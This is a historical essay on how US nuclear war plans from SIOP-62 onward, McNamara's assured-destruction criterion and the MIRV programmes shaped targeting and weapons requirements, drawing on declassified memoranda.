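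The submarines added to the existing problem of coordinating nuclear strikes among several commands. Fighter-bombers could now carry megaton weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff later told Kennedy that a March 1960 review had found that SAC planned to strike only about half of the scheduled targets. Commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned to strike the rest, and often more than one of them wanted the same target. They met to coordinate their plans, but nobody at those meetings could settle disputes. In a second *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* from the Office of the Historian, Gates, by then secretary of defense, complained that the system was cumbersome and used a lot of nuclear material. He expected a single plan to use weapons more efficiently.

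The services also expected the outcome to affect their budgets. In August 1959, General Nathan Twining, the Air Force officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the other chiefs a memorandum with 18 questions about targeting. In it, he warned that "budgetary implications" would somewhat influence their judgments.

### A joint staff under SAC's commander

Gates rejected White's strategic command because he thought SAC and Polaris had too little in common. The Navy wanted the Joint Staff in Washington to write the plan, but Gates rejected that too because the Joint Staff lacked the people and equipment. SAC had large computers and trained targeters, so Gates proposed that its commander, General Thomas Power, write the target list and the war plan as an agent of the Joint Chiefs, with a staff from all the services. Power would not command the other services' forces, and his deputy had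 to come from another service.

Eisenhower wanted a single plan and cared less about who wrote it. He told Gates that the original mistake had been not creating a single service in 1947. He suggested warning the Joint Chiefs that he would replace them all if they did not produce an integrated plan within six months.

Burke took his objections to President Eisenhower in August 1960. His account of the two-hour argument is in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*. He accepted the need for one plan but predicted that SAC's target list would be completely different from the Joint Staff's. He also argued that if the Joint Chiefs' organization could not write such a plan, it would have great difficulty checking one. Twining said the Navy would wreck the scheme. Eisenhower let Power's staff go ahead but put off a final decision so that the Joint Chiefs and the services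 could analyse and correct the result.

On 15 August Burke told Gates he feared that the plan could radically change weapons requirements, force levels and the budget unless others studied it closely, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1960). Gates, who saw the new arrangement as a restraint, said it would let the Joint Chiefs "get hold of SAC". He also expected it to protect the Navy from a later administration that might put its submarines under Air Force command.

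In November 1960 the new organisation, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS), had 146 officers and men from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines, according to Blackburn. Air Force officers headed every division, and most of them also held jobs on the staff of Strategic Air Command (SAC). The justification was that each service's share of the staff should roughly match its share of the forces. By that standard the Air Force was not overrepresented, since SAC alone supplied 84 percent of the weapons committed to the next plan in August 1962. The Army could have had more influence, but Burke complained that it would not send as many officers as the Navy wanted.

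Power settled disagreements within the staff and reported them to the Joint Chiefs with the finished plan. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive, Burke told Navy Secretary William Franke that this meant SAC would win the disagreements.

SAC's methods spread to the whole plan partly because the JSTPS had only about four months to write it. Kistiakowsky found that the plan combined and expanded SAC's earlier war plans rather than taking a new approach. SAC had one points scale for military targets and another for cities and industry. When the planners tried to merge the two target lists, they found the scales mathematically incompatible, so they invented a third, called Omega points. Burke thought the new scale was an arbitrary judgment with "no real mathematical validity", but it helped decide which targets got weapons first.

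### How the staff built SIOP-62

Gates's policy called for "a minimum list of targets" whose destruction would achieve the plan's objectives. The JSTPS produced a considerably longer list, which Carl Kaysen breaks down in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, criticized the plan in detail during that year's Berlin crisis.

| Part of the target list | Installations | Why planners included it |
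|---|---|---|
| Minimum list | 2,220 | To achieve the plan's stated objectives |
| Air defences | 835 | To let bombers reach the other targets |
| Other targets | 674 | Additional value, or a commander's local needs |
| Total | 3,729 | |

The minimum list thus made up about 60 percent of the total. It included air defences because most of the American weapons were on aircraft, which would have to fight their way in. The planners scheduled the first strikes against defences on the border, followed by strikes to clear corridors towards targets deeper inside. A force made up mainly of missiles would not have needed all of those strikes, but in 1961 the United States expected to have only 189 ballistic missiles available over the following eight or nine months.

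To choose aimpoints, analysts grouped neighbouring installations, such as an airfield, a headquarters and a factory, into "target islands" and looked for the spot where one explosion would destroy as many of them as possible. An aimpoint covered three or four installations on average. The totals in the documents range from 1,043 to 1,077 aimpoints, probably because the plan kept changing.

Planners then assigned the alert force, the bombers and missiles that could launch on short warning, to the most important targets. According to the National Security Archive, this force had 1,706 weapons for 725 targets. If there was time to prepare the full force, commanders could launch about 1,500 more weapons. These covered the remaining 335 of the 1,060 targets and added weapons to many of the first 725.

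The JSTPS decided on this use of the later forces before it had finished choosing targets. *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS* (Blouin and Ingelido, 1960) contains the minutes of its policy committee's first meeting, on 14 September 1960. The committee agreed to assign only as many weapons as the desired destruction required. It also agreed that the forces following the alert force would strike the same targets again to improve the odds, and would extend the attack to "lesser priority targets". The first rule limited the weapons assigned to each target, but the second let planners assign any left over to lower-priority targets.

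Planners also had to decide how sure they wanted to be that a weapon would arrive. Kaysen lists the average chances they used. A weapon on a missile had a 52 percent chance of reaching its target and exploding. The figure was 63 percent for a weapon on an all-weather aircraft and 36 percent for one on an aircraft that needed good visibility. The average for all weapons was 57 percent. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is:

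| Average weapons on an aimpoint | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 97% |

Two average weapons would therefore achieve 81 percent, which satisfies the 75 percent minimum Eisenhower had approved. Part of the gap between that minimum and the finished plan's 85 percent average was unavoidable, because planners can't assign a fraction of a weapon. Raising the average from 81 to 85 percent would have taken a third weapon on roughly a third of the aimpoints, or some 400 weapons, about an eighth of the force. That is a substantial number, but the length of the target list and the amount of damage required on each target probably mattered more.

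The damage standard was demanding. Planners counted an installation as destroyed only if it could not produce anything again "without essentially complete reconstruction". They did not count the many more installations they expected to be damaged seriously enough to stop production until repaired. They estimated that the alert force would kill 37 percent of the Soviet population and the full force 54 percent. Kaysen thought these figures too low, partly because they left out everyone who would die after the first 72 hours.

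### The objection to a "capabilities plan"

Blackburn's complaint about an "open ended capabilities plan" was a Navy argument meant to win over the Army, but he drew a useful distinction. Planners working from objectives start with a task and calculate how many weapons it takes, which may leave some unused, while planners working from capabilities start with the available weapons and find targets for all of them.

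The Army had practical reasons to care about the SIOP. Overseas commanders had to commit their nuclear-capable aircraft to it first, so those aircraft could not support troops until they had flown their SIOP missions. A larger attack would also spread more fallout over areas where American soldiers might have to fight. Strategic Air Command's history records that early in 1961 the Army, the Navy, and the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the plan caused too much damage and too many deaths. That June, the Pacific commander's representative on the planning staff repeated the complaint about a capabilities plan and warned that the next SIOP would also be one.

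The planners could answer that they had followed their instructions. Gates had asked for a minimum list, but the same draft instructions told the planners to choose targets according to "the capabilities and limitations of committed forces". Burke conceded that using every committed weapon was entirely within the ground rules.

Because a capabilities plan assigns every weapon a target, it can't show that a force is too large. Any proposal to remove weapons appears to leave a target uncovered, even if that target was one of the 674 extras. This does not prove that SIOP-62 by itself caused the United States to order more weapons. The Hickey Committee's study, on which the plan was based, had concluded that the forces already scheduled for 1963 would be adequate for its own target list.

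### Reviewers and General Power

Eisenhower had wanted everyone to have a chance to check the plan before he made a final decision. Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders met in Omaha on 1 and 2 December 1960 and approved it based on Power's briefing. They had not studied the plan, and the target list was not yet available. Burke accepted the plan because Navy officers had worked on it and everyone agreed it was better than earlier plans. He expected the Joint Chiefs to write better instructions for the next one.

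Kistiakowsky had visited the staff a month earlier. He suspected that cautious damage criteria would lead to overkill and large force requirements, and he recommended reassessing the value of attacking Soviet nuclear forces. He also wanted more competent outsiders, such as the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, to help with the computer work. Power replied that the report showed "a lack of complete familiarization" with the staff's procedures, but the Atlantic commander's representative in Omaha, who knew those procedures, largely agreed with Kistiakowsky.

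The Joint Chiefs asked the services and commands for suggestions. The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands wanted the damage criteria to count fire and radiation as well as blast, so that planners could send fewer weapons. Lynn Eden's later research supports their argument about fire. Leaving fire out matters most for cities and large industrial areas, where it could destroy buildings well beyond the reach of severe blast damage. It matters much less when planners add weapons in case others fail to arrive. If each weapon has only a 57 percent chance of arriving, a planner who wants 90 percent assurance that at least one will arrive needs three, however much damage each one does.

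The planners had some reason to call fire unpredictable, since its spread depends on the weather, haze and what the buildings contain. But they could have used a low estimate instead of assuming that fire did no damage.

Power saw no need to change his methods. In February 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. In June he sent them a study that promised "improvements and refinements". The Atlantic and Pacific representatives attached dissents saying that the methods were practically unchanged. The Atlantic representative asked for the smallest target list that would meet the policy, more realistic assumptions about both sides, and a reserve that commanders could use after seeing the results of the first attack. He also wanted planners to aim to neutralise enemy strengths rather than completely destroy them. The new guidance was late, and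 in July Power told the Joint Chiefs that he could start work under the old guidance if the new guidance had not arrived by August.

That summer the Navy ran its own war game of SIOP-62 and sent Power the results. He called the game's assumptions unrealistic and objected that civilian contractors had learned about the strengths and weaknesses of American forces. The Navy denied any breach of security. Power stopped his own staff's manual war games, had the material destroyed and asked the Joint Chiefs to halt other commands' games that involved SAC's forces. A joint war-gaming group asked for the material in November, after it had been destroyed.

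The Joint Chiefs compromised by barring civilian contractors from war games of current plans but letting commanders test the parts that directly concerned them. There was a case for secrecy, because such games could reveal how American bombers would get past Soviet defences. The restriction also kept out civilian analysts with no stake in the result. In April 1962 the Joint Chiefs directed Power to conduct a full war game of the next plan, although Burke had warned in 1960 that this would mean the staff "inspecting themselves".

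Power was more flexible about the technical assumptions. SAC's history lists the disagreements the staff could not settle and how he decided them in the second half of 1961. The table shows six of the main ones.

| Planning assumption | What SAC's representative wanted | What Power decided |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads that fail to explode | 5% | 2.7% |
| Bombs that fail to explode | 5% | 5% |
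| Average miss by some all-weather aircraft | At least 3,000 feet | Each command's own figure |
| Losses to unknown air defences | 1% per 100 nautical miles | 1% per 200 nautical miles, up to 10% |
| Losses to unknown hazards in low-level flight | 1% per 100 nautical miles | No allowance |
| Losses to enemy attack before launch | No allowance | Include them |

Burke had predicted that SAC would win such disputes, but its representative in this group got what he wanted only on bombs. Four of the changes raised the estimated effectiveness of American weapons, so fewer would be needed for the same result. One of them removed a 10-percentage-point deduction for unknown hazards when a bomber flew 1,000 nautical miles at low level.

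Counting losses before launch had the opposite effect and may have outweighed the rest. A JSTPS study found that enemy action was the largest cause of these losses. Power believed the Joint Chiefs wanted him to include them, and leaving them out would have been hard to defend in a plan for retaliation. He also kept the allowance for darkness and bad weather, over the objections of the Atlantic and Pacific commands, because he thought it better to be pessimistic about American capabilities. The Navy had its own interest in that dispute, since many of its carrier aircraft needed good visibility, so the allowance made them look less useful.

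### Kaysen's alternative

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin. American plans called for a series of ground operations to keep the routes open, and if these failed, the next step could be nuclear war. Kaysen asked whether SIOP-62 was an appropriate response to the defeat of a three-division attack on the road to Berlin. On 5 September he sent General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, a rough outline of a much smaller nuclear attack.

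Kaysen wanted a surprise first strike on the weapons that could reach the United States. He counted 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases closer to America and 16 aimpoints at missile sites, for a total of 88. The first wave would attack the 62 aimpoints at home bases and missile sites. About a third of these were close enough to another for one bomber to hit both within 20 minutes, so 41 bombers could cover them all. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the bombers would fail to arrive, so the plan needed 55. They would fly low and enter at many separate points to avoid warning the Soviet Union. More aircraft would attack the staging bases an hour later.

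He estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet people and probably not many more than 500,000. Most American forces would stay in reserve, and the United States would tell Soviet leaders that it would spare their cities if they spared American and allied ones.

The outline shows how much the requirement depended on the task. SIOP-62 had about twelve times as many aimpoints as Kaysen's plan because it also had to destroy industry, governments and other military forces in several countries. It also had to work in retaliation, after a Soviet attack had destroyed some American bombers. Kaysen's plan did not have to, but it depended on surprise and on knowing where every important base was. He acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than he had allowed for, and that Soviet aircraft might disperse or take off in time. Even a few megatons on American cities could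 kill 5 to 13 million people. He was also proposing to start a nuclear war, though in circumstances where existing plans might have led to a far larger one.

Taylor passed the paper to General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and asked for comments. When the Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on 13 September, they argued against using only part of SIOP-62. About 800 of its roughly 1,000 aimpoints were military, many of them near cities, and the fallout would kill many millions even if no one aimed at a city. Soviet leaders might be unable to tell a limited attack from a full one. The Joint Chiefs also feared that too many options would confuse commanders whose communications had just been bombed. These were serious objections to leaving cities out of the existing plan, but they applied less to Kaysen's 88 aimpoints.

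The briefing also contained an argument against adding weapons. The Joint Chiefs doubted that sending more weapons against military targets would significantly weaken a Soviet strike on the United States, since some Soviet forces would get through in any case. The most important factor was whether the United States struck first.

### SIOP-63

The new guidance reached Omaha on 30 October 1961. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted alternatives to a single all-out attack, and the Joint Chiefs grouped the targets under three tasks. The first covered nuclear forces, the second other military targets outside major cities, and the third targets inside cities, including some industry and government control centres. The president could choose among five options.

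| Option | When | Targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| I | Before an expected Soviet attack | Nuclear forces |
| II | Before an expected Soviet attack | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities |
| III | On warning that an attack had begun | Nuclear forces |
| IV | On warning that an attack had begun | Nuclear forces and other military targets outside cities |
| V | On warning that an attack had begun | All three groups |

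In the first four options, the forces assigned to the remaining targets would stay in reserve. The president could also spare China or any of the Soviet Union's allies. Adding these choices was the largest change that outside pressure produced. The change came from McNamara's office through the Joint Chiefs, who could give Power orders. The commands' dissents had not led to such a change. It also took a lot of work, because planners might have to give one aircraft different targets under different options.

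The all-out attack still came first in the planning. If two options competed for the same forces, the guidance required planners to favour option V. They assigned forces to option III last, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use it. Missiles were too scarce to keep any in reserve, so the reserve consisted of some of the aircraft assigned to cities. Some resistance to flexibility came from outside the Air Force. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the Navy officer who had been Power's deputy, doubted that communications would survive well enough for leaders in Washington to control a selective attack.

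The guidance kept the 90 percent standard for severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear targets. The Joint Chiefs also now explicitly asked for a capabilities plan, which the 1960 critics had opposed. Planners had to set aside enough weapons to significantly damage 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. This rule set only the size of the force for the third task, and planners could aim those weapons at other targets.

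When SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962, commanders had committed 3,419 weapons to it, and they expected the total to reach 3,711 by December. The total for SIOP-62 was 3,267, but that included forces under NATO's commander in Europe, which the SIOP-63 totals leave out. The real increase was therefore larger than the difference between these figures. Some growth was to be expected, because new missiles were entering service and a capabilities plan had to use them.

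*First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (Burr, 2007) reports that about 80 of the weapons were meant for the greater Moscow area, citing a memoir by Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official. At the average delivery chances used for SIOP-62, about 45 would have arrived. They were spread across many targets, including airbases, factories and the centre of the Soviet government. But with that many explosions in and around one city, the official distinction between military and urban targets would have made little difference to the people who lived there.

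The Joint Chiefs had set a firm ceiling only on fallout, limiting the radiation that could reach friendly and neutral countries and the Soviet Union's allies. Planners chose smaller weapons and set them to explode higher in the air, but the expected doses at some monitoring points still exceeded the limits. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan anyway in June 1962. They asked Power to keep looking for a solution and told their own staff to re-examine the limits. Burr suggests that the damage goals may have taken priority, though the relevant passages remain classified.

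McNamara praised Power and his staff. He had obtained a choice of attacks, but he did not press for a systematic restructuring of the plan or a smaller target list. Attacking nuclear forces and sparing cities might have saved many lives in a war, but it also tied the number of warheads required to a fast-growing category of Soviet targets. As intelligence located more nuclear installations, planners added them to the list and the Pentagon's requirement for warheads rose, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018).

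## 1961 to 1988: limits on missiles, growth in warheads and targets

While the planners in Omaha worked on SIOP-63, McNamara was deciding how many missiles to buy. He gave Kennedy his figures in the September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in underground silos by 1967, and 300 more on mobile launchers. McNamara recommended 900 in silos and 100 on mobile launchers. Counting submarine missiles and older types, his force came to 1,887 missiles, compared with 3,569 in the services' proposal. The services' missiles and aircraft would have cost about $10 billion more than his over five years.

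The services mostly asked for their own weapons. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force wanted 600 Minuteman missiles in silos and no Polaris missiles, while the Navy wanted 160 Polaris and 100 Minuteman. The Joint Chiefs then settled on 128 Polaris missiles, enough for eight submarines. The Navy had wanted ten submarines, and the chairman and the Army had favoured six.

McNamara's analysts calculated what each force would destroy in 1967 after absorbing a Soviet attack. They used median assumptions, then pessimistic ones to see what would happen if everything went badly.

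| Target | McNamara's force, median | Services' force, median | McNamara's force, pessimistic | Services' force, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial floor space in cities | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Support airfields | 72% | 96% | 7% | 78% |
| Unprotected long-range missile sites | 82% | 97% | 43% | 97% |
| Hardened long-range missile sites | 7% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

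McNamara told Kennedy that the services' larger force would bring "strongly diminishing returns" and add very little destruction. The table fully supports this for cities but only partly for military targets, because under pessimistic assumptions the larger force did far better against airfields and unprotected missiles. His case for stopping was strongest if the purpose was to threaten cities, which he had not yet made his main measure in 1961. He rejected a "minimum deterrence" force that could only threaten cities, because it could not limit the damage in a war and would do less to deter attacks on allies.

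Soviet missiles were the most uncertain part of the future target list. Forecasts of the number of hardened sites in 1967 ranged from 400 to 1,100, although nobody had evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening any. Instead of buying enough missiles for the worst forecast, McNamara took the cheaper option of expanding the factories so that they could produce more than 60 Minutemen a month. A new missile would take about 26 months from order to operation, and he was confident that he would learn of a larger Soviet build-up in time. The next year he rejected an Air Force proposal for a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. According to the National Security Archive, he told Kennedy that about 100 Soviet intercontinental missiles would survive such a strike in 1968.

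### Assured destruction as a stopping rule

By late 1963 McNamara had a formal test of sufficiency, called assured destruction. After a Soviet first strike, American forces had to be able to destroy 150 cities, 30 percent of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry, and the government and military controls. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, used the test to argue for fewer missiles. Gordon (1963) attached the Pentagon's own estimates for 1969 to his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. The estimates vary only the number of Minuteman missiles and hold the bombers and submarines constant.

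| Minuteman missiles | Population killed, expected | Industry destroyed, expected | Population killed, pessimistic | Industry destroyed, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

Under expected conditions, the United States could meet these two percentages with no Minuteman missiles. Under pessimistic conditions, it needed about 1,000, and another 400 would raise each percentage by only three points.

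Returns from additional warheads fall quickly because the first weapons go to the largest cities and later ones to smaller towns. Alain Enthoven, who led McNamara's systems analysts, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published a table showing this in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives the table's figures for 100 and 200 one-megaton warheads. If 100 reached their targets, they would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. If 200 did, they would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry, an increase of 13 percentage points in industrial destruction for twice as many warheads.

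People who wanted smaller arsenals still used the calculation. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) drew on a 1967 version when they outlined a "finite-deterrence" force. They estimated that one 100-kiloton warhead, small by the standards of the time, could destroy about 50 square kilometres of a large city, an area where some 100,000 people would typically live.

Like the Navy's finite deterrence, assured destruction could limit weapons requirements because its target list did not grow with Soviet forces. McNamara's 1961 list had 200 urban and industrial aimpoints for 1965 and 200 for 1967. According to *In the Shadow of MAD* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, later said that the doctrine "was a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily".

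But the rule allowed a wide margin. In the magazine's account, McNamara's staff gave the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each enough warheads to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists 400 as the total McNamara thought sufficient in 1964, so the three forces together had about three times what he considered enough. Admiral Burke had believed 232 warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union, though he too wanted extra submarines to allow for losses.

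The percentages were also a matter of judgment, as Enthoven and Smith acknowledged. Their book gives the standard as 20 to 25 percent of the population, down from 30 percent in 1963. Two hundred delivered megatons would meet the lower standard but fall well short of the 1963 one.

### How McNamara arrived at 1,000

In August 1963 the Pentagon was using assured destruction to justify 1,200 Minuteman missiles. The covering note to a White House critique of the argument, *Comment on DOD Memorandum*, predicted that Enthoven would respond by changing the rationale "without changing the figures". *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* told Kennedy's national security adviser that Kaysen seemed to believe 950 missiles could do almost the same job. Kaysen did not press for a cut.

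Gordon asked for only a small cut: 100 fewer missiles than McNamara proposed for 1966, with the goal of 1,200 for 1969 unchanged. He listed three arguments he expected against it. The first, that intelligence was uncertain, was the only one related to Soviet strength. The second was that McNamara had already cut the Air Force's request substantially and the other chiefs had agreed to his figure. The third was that Congress and the public might not accept the first military budget without a further build-up of strategic forces.

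In late 1964 McNamara lowered the goal to 1,000 missiles. General Earle Wheeler, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*. He wanted the other 200 missiles restored and suggested covering much of the cost with the $515 million saved by retiring older ones. He accepted assured destruction as a measure but wanted the American capability to be "substantially greater" than the Soviet one. This would have removed the limit on the American force, because its required size would have risen with Soviet capability.

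McNamara's 1961 plan included 1,000 Minutemen, 900 fixed and 100 mobile, two years before assured destruction became the doctrine that justified that number. In between, the goal had been as high as 1,300. This fits the view, associated with Desmond Ball's 1980 study of Kennedy's missile programme, *Politics and Force Levels*, that the figure was a political bargain. The documents support a modest version of that view. The calculations gave McNamara good grounds for refusing 2,300 missiles but little basis for choosing between 950 and 1,200, and within that range the attitudes of the chiefs and Congress could decide the matter.

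### The war plan keeps its own standards

McNamara used assured destruction to decide which forces to buy. The planners in Omaha worked from separate instructions and assigned targets to whatever forces he bought. The Joint Staff reviewed those instructions in 1964, and General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman, circulated the result to the other chiefs. *Review of the SIOP Guidance* (Taylor, 1964) still describes the SIOP as "a capabilities plan".

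The instructions for SIOP-64 set a goal of 90 percent damage expectancy for most targets and a ceiling of 95 percent at any one aimpoint. The ceiling did not apply to the highest-priority targets, the bases and launch sites of Soviet nuclear forces. According to the National Security Archive, the standard for those was 95 percent in practice. Moving from 90 to 95 percent could add a third weapon at an aimpoint. The Joint Staff doubted that 95 percent was an "economical weight of effort", but it recommended only that the next instructions be more specific.

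McNamara's language was added to the war plan. New objectives required an assured capability to destroy cities and industry under all conditions. The Joint Staff therefore proposed giving these targets equal priority with Soviet nuclear forces when American forces had been on normal alert before a Soviet attack, but it did not propose dropping any military targets in exchange. Taylor questioned the continued priority for military targets in the other cases and asked whether planners should shift more weapons to cities.

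The review also includes a case in which planners lowered a standard. The Joint Staff had studied what it would take to destroy China as a "viable" society. Killing 30 percent of the population, about 213 million people, would have taken an "exorbitant" effort because 84 percent of the Chinese lived in the countryside. Destroying 70 percent of industrial floor space, the standard used for the Soviet Union, would have meant attacking 50 cities. Destroying half the floor space and killing 30 percent of the urban population would have meant attacking only 30, about as many as SIOP-64 already covered. The planners had fitted the standard to the existing plan, though in this case the change reduced the number of weapons required.

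Figures for 1971 that William Burr found in Nixon administration papers show the balance between cities and military targets more clearly. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr 2005) lists the five main attacks.

| Attack | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive: nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive: nuclear and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
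| Pre-emptive: all targets, including cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory: nuclear and other military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory: all targets, including cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

About three-quarters of the weapons in the largest attack were assigned to Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities. Including the targets in cities added 4,300 installations but only 700 weapons, because many of the installations were close together. A requirement based on cities alone would have been far smaller.

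SIOP-62 had covered 3,729 installations with 3,267 weapons. By 1971 the list had grown by about three-quarters and the number of weapons by less than a third. These figures are approximate and may not count the same things. The National Security Archive gives about 1,750 weapons for the attack on nuclear forces in 1969 and 3,200 in 1971. The attack may have grown that fast, but the 1969 figure may instead be a count of targets, because it is so close to the 1,700 installations of 1971. The government has never declassified any version of the SIOP, and officials outside the military did not examine the target list in detail until a review that began in 1989.

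### More warheads on the same missiles

McNamara's ceiling limited the number of missiles but not the warheads on each one. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget, kept Minuteman at 1,000 missiles but recommended that 400 of them be a new model, Minuteman III, with multiple independent re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target. The memorandum also recommended 31 submarines with a new missile, Poseidon, that would carry MIRVs too.

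Minuteman III had three warheads, and the 1,000 Minutemen would carry 1,800 in all. The submarines would carry 16 Poseidon missiles each, or 496 in total, typically with ten warheads per missile. Together the two programmes would put about 6,800 warheads on fewer than 1,500 missiles.

An early justification for MIRVs was that they could get through the missile defences the Soviet Union was developing, since a defender can run out of interceptors if every missile arrives as several warheads. McNamara had already counted on decoys and multiple warheads for this purpose in 1961. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted such defences to a few sites, but the United States kept installing MIRVs. By the third test this looks like a ratchet, because the requirement outlasted one of its main reasons. But the treaty might have failed, and the warheads were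 by then also useful against the growing number of Soviet missile silos.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) left a similar gap. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine missiles but did not limit MIRVs. Launchers were easier to verify than warheads, since satellites could photograph a silo but could not count the warheads inside. With launchers fixed, adding warheads was the obvious way for either side to cover more targets. By the time the second agreement was signed in 1979, both countries had thousands of MIRVs. That agreement limited the number of missiles with MIRVs and the number of warheads on each type of missile, but the Senate never ratified it.

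Counts of American strategic weapons vary with the person counting.

| Date | Weapons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | About 6,000 | Strategic warheads, as McNamara recalled |
| August 1962 | 3,419 | Weapons committed to SIOP-63 |
| 1971 | About 4,200 | Weapons in the largest SIOP attack |
| 1973 | 7,000 to 8,000 | Strategic weapons, as Henry Kissinger recalled |

McNamara gave his figure in an interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave his in 1979, and Leitenberg (1985) quotes it in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*. Kissinger put the total for 1962 at about 2,000, a third of what McNamara remembered for the year before. By Kissinger's figures, the force roughly quadrupled in eleven years, but measured from McNamara's it grew by a third at most. The SIOP-63 figure is the safest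 starting point because it comes from a document of the time. Measured from that figure, the number appears to have about doubled.

But the total stockpile, which includes battlefield weapons, shrank. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* puts the decline between 1967 and 1983 at 30 percent. The Department of Energy's later figures show a decline of about a quarter, from 31,255 weapons to 23,305. Total explosive power fell by 75 percent between 1960 and 1983, according to Hudson, mainly because more accurate weapons left little use for the largest bombs. These declines show that military planning did not raise every weapons requirement. Growth was concentrated in missile warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, and the services retired other weapons as they lost their use.

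### How smaller options led to new requirements

A policy of restraint could raise weapons requirements. The Kennedy administration wanted NATO to rely more on conventional forces and less on early use of nuclear weapons. A study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) concluded that the more NATO planned for a conventional defence, the more it needed small, short-range nuclear weapons. If NATO waited before using nuclear weapons, Soviet troops would already be in close contact with its own, and large weapons would kill both. This reasoning holds if NATO would eventually use nuclear weapons. The recommended stockpile was also based partly on limits that officials had already set on money and nuclear material, so the amount available helped determine the requirement.

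A similar process took place with strategic weapons. Nixon and Kissinger were startled by their first SIOP briefing in January 1969. They did not believe a president could credibly threaten attacks on that scale in a crisis over Berlin or the Middle East. Kissinger called it the "horror strategy" and pressed the Pentagon for smaller options. The Joint Chiefs answered that year that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. When Kissinger visited SAC in 1970, its commander reported that the briefers had deliberately left out parts of the plan.

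Serious work began in 1972, when a Pentagon panel under John Foster, the director of defence research, proposed major, selective and limited attacks. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered planners to prepare limited options that might end a war early. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger issued detailed instructions in April, and the first SIOP based on them took effect in early 1976.

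Limited options added to weapons requirements, although in principle they could have lowered them, since a strike on a few targets needs few weapons. The large attacks stayed in the plan in case restraint failed, and the new instructions could still set damage expectancies of 90 percent or more. Planners also received a new objective for the large attacks, which was to prevent the Soviet Union from recovering as a major power. They had to identify the factories and other facilities that mattered most to recovery and plan moderate damage to about 70 percent of the economic base that supported war. By contrast, the instructions described the limited options only in general terms.

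In June 1972, Schlesinger, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Kissinger's committee that limited strikes would be possible only if American missiles were accurate enough to destroy hardened targets. Burr identifies this as the idea behind the MX, a large missile with ten warheads that the Air Force deployed in the 1980s. Philip Odeen, a member of Kissinger's staff, warned in January 1973 that nobody had settled how far the country should go in buying forces to support the new policy.

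The last new requirement was for command centres. A president could order one huge retaliatory attack before the bombs arrived, but in a limited war leaders would have to survive the first strikes, learn what had happened, perhaps negotiate, and send new orders. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group found in 1960 that a small number of missiles could destroy the few protected sites available to American leaders. Its report proposed adding mobile command posts, and Chapla (1961) sent it to the White House in *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 3*. Nearly a decade later, a Pentagon study found that the command centres still lacked the "survivability and capability" for limited nuclear war. Improving them did not require more warheads, and it could make any war plan safer by reducing the pressure to fire early.

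The Air Force and RAND had been studying selective attacks since the late 1960s. But most of the pressure for such options came from civilians, and some officers doubted the idea. General John Meyer, SAC's commander, said in 1973 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. Kissinger's own policy planners at the State Department worried that talk of controlled escalation would breed overconfidence. Kissinger wrote on their paper that it was good but that he disagreed with much of it.

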